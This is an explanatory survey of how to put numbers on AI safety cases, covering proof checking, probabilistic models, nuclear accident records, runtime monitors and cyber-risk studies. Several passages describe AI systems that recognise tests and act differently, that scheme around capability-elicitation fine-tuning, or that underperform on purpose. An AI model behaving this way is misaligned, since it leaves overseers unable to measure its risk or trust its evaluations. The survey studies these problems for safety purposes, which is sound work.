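By late 2026, AI systems could prove research-level theorems and write the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. This matters for safety cases because a proof is often much harder to find than to check. Zaiser and colleagues note that some earlier methods require the user to supply the general form of a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. They argue that finding this form is the difficult part because it already requires a good understanding of the program.

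An AI system could propose the invariant, or the scoring function for a certificate, and a checker could reject it if it was wrong. Nobody would then need to trust the AI system, and a failed attempt would waste only computing time. Diabolo already divides the work this way, without a language model. Fast numerical software computes a candidate solution that may contain rounding errors, and Diabolo then checks it with exact arithmetic. If AI systems could also repair a proof after each change to the controller, engineers might be able to keep a safety case up to date for a system that changes every few months.

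AI does not remove the worst-case hardness. In the network that encodes a puzzle, proving that the final variable has a probability of zero also proves that the puzzle has no solution. Most computer scientists believe that some unsolvable puzzles have no short proof for an AI to find. AI will help most with systems that designers have kept simple enough to have a short proof.

The checker also confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. An AI system could prove that if the software monitor and the shutdown system fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability of both failing is 1 in 100 million. The proof would be correct even if the two shared a faulty pressure gauge and the real probability of both failing was 1 in 100,000. A correct proof could also be irrelevant, for example if its formal definition of "blackout" covered only the loss of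 power to every customer at once. If the assumptions contradict each other, the checker will accept a proof of any bound.

People would still have to read the definitions and assumptions, though not the proof. For a firewall, these might fill a few pages. For a world model that includes the public's behaviour, they could fill thousands, and reading them would take more work than any other step.

### Existing languages or new infrastructure

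The results favour existing probabilistic programming languages for estimates. These languages can sample from almost any model that a computer can run, and rare-event methods make low probabilities practical to estimate when the analyst knows the main routes to failure. A new modelling language would not make a missed route any easier to find by sampling. The hardness results would also still apply, because ordinary Bayesian networks are a special case of the richer models it would describe.

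Diabolo and the tool by Basgöze and colleagues both take probabilistic programs as input, so guaranteed bounds do not require a completely new kind of language. But no tool described here can handle continuous failure rates, worst-case choices and a large neural controller together. An engineer who used a different tool for each would need a reliable way to combine the results, which is much of what Safeguarded AI aims to build.

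The best computational argument for new infrastructure is that large systems have too many states to check one by one. Fifty batteries with ten states each have 10⁵⁰ combined states, far more than any model checker could examine individually. If engineers can verify each battery separately against a guarantee, they only need to examine 500 states and prove that the guarantees fit together. Assume-guarantee rules make this possible in principle. Without them, the most practical option for a large system is sampling, which can't rule out a missed route to failure.

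How much a missed route matters depends on how far the estimate is below the limit. If a sampled estimate is one-thousandth of the limit, the system would still meet the limit even if the analyst had missed a route 100 times as likely as all the others combined. If the estimate is half the limit, a missed route slightly more likely than all the others combined would put the system over.

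## How far can the model's fit to the real world be trusted?

A calculation gives only the risk in the model, even if a computer has checked every step. If the model leaves out a cause of accidents, the real risk can be far higher, whatever language the model is written in. The nuclear industry has compared calculated risks with real accidents for longer than almost any other, and experts still dispute the result. AI systems add another difficulty because, unlike reactors, they may behave differently when they detect signs of testing.

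### More data can make a wrong model more confident

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the real process. Suppose the company with the AI controller assumes that each site has a constant rate of unsafe commands, but a site's rate is actually 0.5 in 10,000 per hour in ordinary weather and 100 times higher in a heatwave, when a sensor gives false readings. After a million hours of ordinary weather and about 50 unsafe commands, the model's range for the rate would be roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in 10,000 per hour. Another million hours of ordinary weather would narrow the range further, but the estimate would still be 100 times too low for the next heatwave.

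Adding the weather to a model written in a probabilistic programming language (PPL) takes only a few lines, but someone has to think of including it. A proof that assumes a constant rate would also leave out the weather.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An analyst can allow for such mistakes by estimating how likely they are. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a published risk estimate is really the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind the estimate is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

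P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 in 10 million a year. The analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the model's figure. About 99% of that risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A more refined calculation that lowered the model's figure to 1 in 10 billion would hardly change the total.

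Doubt about the model raises the total risk estimate, even though a wrong model could also exaggerate the risk. An estimate of 1 in 10 million can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

Nobody can measure well how likely an argument is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers are not much like risk models, but another of their examples is closer. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, put the chance of a disaster that destroyed the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would leave a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

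Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument. The argument used the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected bound on the risk was even lower, so the gap turned out to be harmless, but the people who had relied on the argument could not have known that.

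Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, the model and the calculation. Proof checkers help catch errors in the calculation. Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate, and the calculation has a 99% chance of being correct. The chance of at least one flaw is then about 2.1%. A perfect proof checker would lower it to about 1.1%, and most of that would come from the model.

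A second, independent argument can lower the estimated risk further, because both arguments would have to fail. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall risk in the first example falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 2 in 10 million. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider, giving three successive arguments that any black holes it made would be harmless. Two risk models from separate teams would not be independent if both relied on the same mistaken study of how operators behave.

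The company could also limit the harm that occurs when the model is wrong. If a mechanical relief valve kept the risk in that case to 1 in 100,000, the total would again be about 2 in 10 million, and the company wouldn't need a better model to justify the valve.

### The accident record of nuclear power

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that nuclear risk assessments greatly underestimate the risk of accidents. Raju (2014) makes one of the harshest comparisons in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. Areva calculated a core damage frequency of 7.1 in 10 million per reactor-year for its EPR, and Westinghouse calculated 5.1 in 10 million for its AP1000. By the end of 2012, the industry had about 15,247 reactor-years of experience, and Raju counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had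 melted, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Raju calculated a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁷ that the true frequency was as low as either manufacturer's figure.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the EPR and the AP1000 were new designs and the accidents happened at older reactors. Raju allowed for improvement over time and still got tiny probabilities, but assumed that safety had improved at most 50-fold since the early commercial reactors. The manufacturers' figures were 700 to 1,000 times lower than the historical average, so the assumption ruled out an improvement that large from the start. Raju does show that past reactors were, on average, far less safe than the new designs are supposed to be. Confirming the AP1000's figure from operation alone would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident.

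It is fairer to compare the record with estimates for older plants. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) give a typical range for core damage of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Even at the top of this range, they would expect only about one such accident in the industry's history, but they count three to five, depending on whether Fukushima's three damaged reactors count as one accident or three.

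Other counts come from *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, and *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| Source | Accidents with core damage | Reactor-years | Observed frequency |
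|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Wheatley and colleagues, Fukushima as three | 5 | About 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Visualizing Energy, Fukushima as one | 10 | Over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Siu and colleagues, United States only | 1 | About 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

The totals differ partly because the authors disagree about how badly a core must be damaged to count. Fukushima raises a separate problem, because a single tsunami disabled three reactors. All three belong in the average rate, as Raju argues, since all three contributed to the operating experience, but they are only one piece of evidence about how often such events happen.

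The choice affects the conclusion. If Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count as three independent events in 15,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least three such events would be 19% at a true frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and 0.05% at 1 in 100,000. The record is therefore compatible with the highest estimates for older plants but not with the lowest, at least when those estimates are treated as averages over the industry's whole history.

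Siu and colleagues think worldwide counts are too crude for regulation because they treat reactors of different designs, sites and decades as exchangeable. They report estimates for individual US plants that range from 4 to 100 in a million, and many plants made changes after Three Mile Island. These differences are a good reason not to use the worldwide average for a particular plant, but they don't show that the plant's own estimate is right. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the plant's estimate and the worldwide average should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

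Near misses provide more data than accidents. For each event at a US reactor that could have led to core damage, Wheatley and colleagues take an estimate of the probability that it would have. They add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. Ten events with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, in 1,000 reactor-years, would give a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. By this method, the US frequency fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, to a level similar to current risk assessments. However, the probabilities come from the same kind of model that the method is meant to check. Wheatley and colleagues also report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

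The parts of these models that use pooled data have fit the real world better. Siu and colleagues report that the models' failure rates for individual components generally agree with operating experience. The larger errors tend to come from events that the models leave out or wrongly treat as independent. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. Analysts also developed detailed fire models only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

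Fewer small failures don't necessarily mean that the worst accidents have become less severe. Sornette and colleagues analysed 99 costly nuclear events and found that their rate fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but the proportion that became extremely costly did not change significantly. An AI developer who halved minor incidents could not assume that a smaller share of the remaining ones would turn into disasters.

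According to Siu and colleagues, published uncertainty ranges for core damage typically span a factor of ten or more, but usually reflect only uncertainty about the parameters. They leave out doubts about the model itself and hazards outside its scope, such as sabotage. A regulator's comparison of the top of such a range with a risk limit would therefore be valid only if the model was right.

### Objections to formal world models, and Ammann's replies

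Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that anyone can model the surroundings of a powerful AI system well enough to guarantee its safety. Nuclear engineers have the advantage of knowing what a reactor is supposed to do.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) describes how NASA engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software. Even if verification eliminated every software fault, the failure rate would fall only from about 50% to 40%. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues that a formal world model leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the model matches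 the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather examine the possible threats directly.

Ammann agrees that any guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model can be cautious instead of exact. The two sides disagree most clearly about dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate an entire human body for years. They would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann's screening test, which checks whether a virus's proteins could help it enter human cells, needs neither a full-body simulation nor such detailed data.

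The test shows that answering a narrow safety question can be much easier than making a full prediction. It also shows how a cautious model can leave out a route to harm. Dickson notes that someone could use gene editing to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell, which a test for viruses that enter cells on their own would not cover.

Ammann's other example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Ammann says this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but acknowledges that the simplification had no proven error bound. A PPL model can use the same sort of simplification, with pessimistic values for the parameters. It would need sets of distributions or a separate proof to guarantee a result for every value in a range.

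People also disagree about how much a cautious model has to predict. In comments on Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, one reader considered a model that checks code written by an AI system for hidden security flaws. The reader argued that the model might need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI to recognise the flaws, and would have to block all the code if it couldn't. Another commenter replied that the model only has to predict what matters for the safety specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will survive a certain earthquake without modelling the Earth's climate. The bridge comparison works well for a controller with a few measurable limits, such as a maximum pressure, but poorly for a general-purpose AI that can affect the same outcome in countless ways.

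Ammann also suggests verifying the system for only a short period, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless someone could verify it again. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, if the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 100 steps warrants at least 99% confidence, compared with 37% for 10,000 steps. But over a hundred such periods, confidence falls to 37% unless people find and correct the model's errors between them. Short approvals would help a PPL model in the same way, since analysts could update it with new data before each renewal.

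A runtime monitor would compare incoming data with the model's predictions while the system is operating, and hand control to a simpler backup if they differed too much. In the example where doubt about the model raised the risk to 1 in 100,000, a monitor that caught nine in ten model errors before they could cause harm would lower it to about 1.1 in a million. A system with a guarantee still needs a monitor because the guarantee holds only while the model fits, and a monitor can detect when it stops fitting.

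In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that the next few steps will keep the system in states from which the backup can recover, not that the main controller is always safe. If the system would leave those states, the backup takes over.

On the power grid that lost a large generator, the frequency fell by about 0.2 hertz per second, and relays disconnected customers at 48.8 hertz. If the backup needs two seconds to stop the fall, it must take over before the frequency reaches 49.2 hertz. If the remaining generators store only half as much energy as the model assumes, the frequency falls twice as fast and the backup must take over at 49.6 hertz, so a monitor set to 49.2 hertz would act too late. The safety of the backup therefore also depends on a model, although a much smaller one that engineers can test by switching off a generator.

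PPLs are well suited to monitoring because a probabilistic program can calculate how surprising each new observation is. This is probably the most useful of Ammann's replies for people who want to start with existing tools, since a monitor can reduce the risk even if nobody has proved anything about the main controller. Monitoring helps less when the first sign of an error is the accident itself, or when no backup can undo the harm, such as when a chatbot has given someone instructions for making a weapon.

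Finally, Ammann restricts the approach to domains that scientists understand well. This is sensible for either kind of model, but a model could still leave something out. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the relevant theory. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model neglected reactions of lithium-7. Ammann's restriction also means conceding part of Dickson's case, since Dickson worries most about threats that involve people and complex environments. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could still be valuable together, especially if they protected critical infrastructure.

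### Predicting what happens and predicting the effect of a change

A model can pass every check by a monitor and still wrongly predict the effect of a new safety measure. Zou (2026) explains why in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* by distinguishing predictive models from causal ones. A predictive model might learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor. For a safety case, engineers also need to know how the risk changes if visibility gets worse, a sensor degrades or someone changes the system. A correlation may not tell them this, because these are questions about causes.

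Suppose a chemical plant has records for 10,000 days, of which 1,000 were hazardous. Operators overrode the AI controller on 800 of the hazardous days and 200 of the calm ones. All the accidents happened on hazardous days:

| | Days | Hazardous days | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators overrode the controller | 1,000 | 800 | 8 |
| Operators did not override it | 9,000 | 200 | 6 |

Accidents were 12 times as common on days with an override, so a predictive model could correctly use an override as a warning sign. But if the company banned overrides because it concluded that they cause accidents, it would make the plant more dangerous. On hazardous days, the accident rate was 1% with an override and 3% without one. If the overrides caused this difference, a ban would have raised the number of accidents from 14 to about 30.

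A PPL can represent either kind of model. To estimate the effect of a ban, the programmer replaces the line that determines when operators override the controller and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The estimate is right only if the rest of the program describes cause and effect correctly. If the records don't show which days were hazardous, two programs could fit them equally well but give different estimates of the ban's effect. The company would then need an experiment, or an expert who knows why operators intervene.

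Zou also points out that a system's perception software, simulator, runtime monitor and safety case may contain different assumptions about its operating limits. A car's simulator might assume visibility of at least 100 metres while its monitor allows driving down to 50. Even if both worked as designed, the safety case would not cover driving when visibility is between 50 and 100 metres.

### AI systems that recognise a test

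An AI system may be able to tell when it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a pump operated the same way behaves the same whether or not an engineer is testing it. Some language models already write during evaluations that they suspect they are being tested.

If an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test, tests and real use are no longer exchangeable, and a hierarchical model that pools them will give the wrong answer. Suppose a system passes 30,000 tests without a harmful action. If the tests represent real use, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the system recognises 90% of the tests and never acts harmfully in those, only the other 3,000 are informative about real use, and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 99%, the bound is 1 in 100, and if it recognises them all, the tests provide no bound on its failure rate in real use.

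A modeller can add a parameter for the share of tests that the system recognises with one line of code in a probabilistic programming language (PPL), but data for estimating it is hard to find. The system's written reasoning might show when it suspects a test, but it could also recognise one without writing that down. Testers can make tests more realistic, and developers can collect data from real use, although failures at that stage can cause harm.

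### Isolation that fails

An AI system can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. For example, testers might ask an AI to break into the computers on a network they believe is isolated, and tell it that everything there is simulated. If someone has accidentally left the network connected to the internet, the AI could break into a real company's computers. It could do this without deceiving anyone, by following its instructions and overlooking signs that the computers were real.

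A risk model for such tests might treat the isolated network and the AI's restraint as two barriers. Suppose the isolation fails in 1 test in 1,000, and the analyst assumes that an AI with access to real systems would attack them 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1 in a million per test. But if the AI believes what the testers told it, its restraint provides almost no protection, and the risk is close to 1 in 1,000. The analyst would therefore have to include the AI's beliefs about its surroundings in the model.

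A proof that the AI could not leave the test network might not reveal the problem either, since it would describe the network the testers intended to build. Dickson similarly objects that people who receive a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them matches the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods to confirm that a proof belongs to a particular system, but acknowledges that people would also have to trust the hardware.

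Monitoring traffic could be an easier way to check network isolation. Any traffic to an outside address would show that the model of the network was wrong, and a separate device could cut the connection immediately. Someone other than the person who set up the test network should configure that device, because otherwise one misunderstanding could defeat both the isolation and the device.

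## What happened when people put numbers on safety cases for AI?

Most published attempts to put numbers on AI safety cases concern cyberattacks, where there is more data than for other harms AI might cause. The calculations were easy to do with existing software, but the researchers had much more trouble justifying the numbers they started with.

A safety case can involve both the probability of the harm and the probability that the argument about the harm is right, which are easy to confuse. The overall risk depends on both, as in Ord and colleagues' formula. Researchers have tried to estimate both, and the older work is mostly about confidence in the argument.

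### A warning from older safety cases

Safety engineers proposed formulas for confidence long before anyone wrote a safety case for AI. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that track belief and uncertainty separately, and one took weighted averages. Most of the inventors had supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, changed them slightly and looked for implausible answers. They found implausible answers for nine of the 12 methods, and two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce.

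One counterexample is an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with all 21 hazards. The analyst rates how sufficient, insufficient or uncertain each piece of evidence is, and the method combines these ratings into one for the whole argument. The argument passes if it is clearly more sufficient than uncertain.

| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain | Result |
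|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence on every hazard | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Pass |
| Very poor evidence on hazard 20 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.10 | Pass |
| The same, with hazards 1 to 19 listed as one | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.87 | Fail |

In the second version, the evidence on hazard 20 has a sufficiency of only 0.05, but the argument still passes because the evidence on the other hazards is good. Yet evidence that one hazard is under control is no reason to think another is. The third version describes the same system and the same evidence, with only some entries in the list merged, but the argument fails.

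When Graydon and Holloway tested another method, they cut the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, but the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

Ordinary probability theory can prevent good evidence from hiding bad evidence in this way. If an argument needs all its claims to be true, then

1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ P(all claims are true) ≤ lowest confidence in any claim,

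where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. These limits, called Fréchet bounds, hold whether or not the claims are independent. If 20 claims have 99% confidence and one has 5%, confidence in the conclusion can be at most 5%. If all 21 have 99%, it is between 79% and 99%.

The bounds correct the formula, but someone still has to supply inputs such as the 99%. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim. They also describe an experiment in which 31 students rated the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When the students rated the same argument again, their ratings typically changed by 0.6 to 1 point. The older methods therefore all lacked reliable inputs, and some also used bad rules for combining claims, which existing mathematics could correct.

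### From a diagram to a probability

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed a method for making safety cases for advanced AI, with an optional step of giving each claim a probability. The developer first replaces the vague claim that the AI "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific ones, such as that nobody will copy the model from the company's servers, and then draws a diagram of which claims support which.

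Meeting their example of an acceptable risk, 0.1%, would require very strong evidence. If a case had ten essential claims, and a catastrophe followed whenever one was false, each claim could have, on average, only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. A false claim would often do no harm, so the real requirement may be looser. But to show that, the developer would need to estimate, for each claim, how likely a catastrophe is if that claim is false.

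Some of the claims are also hard to test. To argue that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe, the developer must show that its testers are about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous uses. A test score can't establish that with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 kinds of argument by how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be, and how well they would work for very powerful AI. None got the top rating on all three. The difficulty is getting good enough evidence, since the diagram and the arithmetic are simple.

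### Seven numbers in a cyber safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried the calculation on part of a safety case. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a published template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In this method, engineers check that the argument is logically sound before they give it any numbers. They also look for "defeaters", reasons part of the argument might be wrong.

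The part they chose claims that if someone invents a new kind of attack with the AI's help, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues used made-up probabilities to show how the method works:

| Step | Confidence in the step, given the evidence | Confidence in the assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
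| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% |
| The three steps together are enough | | 80% |

If the seven numbers are independent, multiplying them gives a confidence of about 17%. Without assuming independence, the lower Fréchet bound is zero, because the doubts add up to 150%. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven would need to be about 99.3%. A full safety case has many more components, and with 70 equally uncertain ones, each would need to be about 99.93%.

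Barrett and colleagues think such high figures would be extremely difficult to justify, especially for predictions about people. The third step, for example, depends on whether executives would shut down a profitable product within a day.

The formula can make the result look worse because it multiplies the probabilities of the steps. A developer who adds a relevant but slightly uncertain claim lowers the overall score, so a thorough case can rank below a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts correct for this by hand, but the correction is subjective. Multiplication also ignores connections between the steps, such as a shared budget or team. A Bayesian network, which existing languages can already express, could represent these connections, as well as claims with more than one source of support. The developer would still have to show that separate arguments for the same claim were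 independent.

### A panel of simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more reproducible source of probabilities than an engineer's opinion. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to simulate a panel of 50 experts with roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each simulated expert gave estimates, received a summary of the panel's answers, and could revise its estimates in up to five rounds.

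The team first tested the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But a cautious panel can be well calibrated even if it can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if 40% of the events happened, a panel that answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated.

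The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was a real problem. For example, it gave 69% to the concern that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and 67% to the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the concern that an AI might scheme to get around the fine-tuning that testers use to reveal its abilities.

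When the team repeated the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the panel is consistent, but weak evidence that its estimates are accurate. Graydon and Holloway had pointed out that a method that always reports medium confidence is also repeatable. A better test would check whether the panel gives very different answers for a defeater that engineers have fixed and one they have not.

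If the eight defeaters were independent, the panel's figures would imply only about a 1 in 3,700 chance that none was a real problem. That would be a poor basis for release, but the template was unfinished, and Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix most of the defeaters.

The risk from new kinds of attack may be impossible to quantify reliably. The template relies on monitoring after release because nobody can test in advance for kinds of attack that don't exist yet. If the monitoring might miss such an attack, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk. The assessor then has to estimate how likely these unknown attacks are and how much damage they would do.

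The numbers were more useful for deciding what to work on. In another calculation with made-up inputs, resolving the main doubt about monitoring raised overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the main doubt about the shutdown raised it only to 20%. A team with time for only one should start with monitoring, unless that would take far more work. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the process can improve a safety case even though credible overall figures are very hard to get. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend such figures mainly for less critical systems.

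### From test scores to damage

AI companies publish many numbers about their models, but few of them are estimates of risk. Anthropic, for example, reports scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and the companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities like hacking. By 2025, according to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to include safety cases in their frameworks. But the frameworks did not include estimates of how many more attacks to expect from a model with a higher score, or how much the safeguards would reduce the damage.

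In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the damage directly by building nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the four quantities in their general method: the number of attackers, attempts per year, the chance of completing every step of an attack, and the damage, measured here in dollars.

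The team calculated the damage at three levels of AI: almost none, the best available in October 2025, and an AI that could solve every task in Cybench and in BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. At the time, the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

They could use some records of past attacks to estimate the level without AI. Their model of ransomware attacks on small companies started with about 700 criminal affiliates, who carry out attacks with software from a larger group. This total assumes three large groups with 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones with 50 each. They assumed about 200 of these affiliates were skilled teams, 80 of which attack companies of the right size. Of those 80, 32 both encrypt and steal data, and about ten get in through flaws in public-facing software.

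Other plausible assumptions gave a low figure of 1 team and a high figure of 40. Each team makes between 75 and 500 attempts a year, most likely 200. The most likely values imply 2,000 attempts a year, and combining the two low figures or the two high figures gives a range of 75 to 20,000. This range reflects uncertainty in only two of the four quantities and doesn't yet include any effect of AI.

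Part of the difficulty is that the sources count different things. Records of one large ransomware group suggest about three successful attacks per affiliate each year. A worldwide count of ransomware "attempts" implies about 160,000 a year per criminal, perhaps because it includes automated scans for weaknesses. The shared ontology that Kaufmann and Leventov want would help analysts distinguish these counts, but it would not provide the missing data on failed attacks, which criminals and their victims have little reason to publish.

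### How far the experts disagreed

No data link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so the team asked experts. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if it had full access to an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for the small-company ransomware model alone. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

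Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts' estimates with human experts' estimates on the ransomware model. For probabilities, the simulated experts' answers were on average within 6% of the human ones. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if two quantities are each 70% lower, the final result is about one-eleventh as large. In some cases, the two groups' estimates of how much AI raises the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

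The simulated experts also agreed with each other more and gave narrower ranges, so the eight models that rely on them may look more precise than they would have with human experts. That would matter to a regulator, because a narrow range could fall entirely below a limit when a wider range that better reflected the uncertainty would not.

The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But part of the drop came from how the experts gave their ranges. Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is 10, but it could be as low as 1 or as high as 40. The average is then well above 10. An expert who thinks AI makes no difference, but answers "between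 8 and 12", unintentionally lowers the average to about 10.

The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave ranges that were hardly wider than the others', although wider ranges might be expected from them.

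The team handled disagreement well in one respect. Each simulation run uses all of one randomly chosen expert's answers, so the results preserve the kind of split between experts that the Gaia Network's pooling rule could hide.

### Would a better modelling language have helped?

Murray and colleagues used Bayesian networks and ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. Existing probabilistic programming languages can easily express and run both, so computation was a minor obstacle. The team also considered several alternatives, but a richer language would have needed even more data. Stochastic Petri nets, which are related to the nets Safeguarded AI is building on, can show how an attack develops over time, but they need numbers that people have rarely observed. Networks with sets of probabilities can represent ignorance more clearly but can be slow to compute.

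The team chose a simple model partly to limit the work for the experts. The model does not let the number of attackers depend directly on the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose AI is equally likely to help a lot (40 attackers with a 10% success rate) or little (10 attackers with a 2% success rate). If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is 2.1. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 1.5. Adding this connection would take a few lines of code, but someone would have to estimate how strong it is.

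The networks also have no hierarchical priors, so estimates in one of the nine models don't inform the others. Partial pooling could let the models share estimates of, say, how much AI helps attackers get into a computer network, which might smooth out some of the odd results. But these estimates are expert opinions, and if the experts all made the same mistake, pooling would make that mistake look better supported.

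The models are also limited because they estimate average damage per year, which could be the same for attacks that cause $1 billion in damage every year and one that causes $100 billion once a century. A limit on catastrophes would treat these very differently. Murray and colleagues asked experts how uncertain they were about averages, not about the worst attacks. They say this probably makes the estimate of total risk too low when a few extreme attacks cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately. They also warn that if tests fail to bring out an AI's full abilities, perhaps because it underperforms on purpose, all the models would underestimate the risk at the same time.

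Other researchers have tried coarser or narrower estimates. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts likelihoods into broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities. Bands make sense when experts disagree by a factor of ten, but a band that contains the risk limit cannot show whether a system meets it. Luca Righetti has estimated how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI enabled a given share of science students to make a dangerous virus. Experimenters could measure that share, but someone would still have to estimate how many of those students would want to cause an epidemic.

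### Checks against real events

To test their review process, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of a model's 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch large errors, at least in a field they know well. The experiment did not test whether they would catch errors that most experts share.

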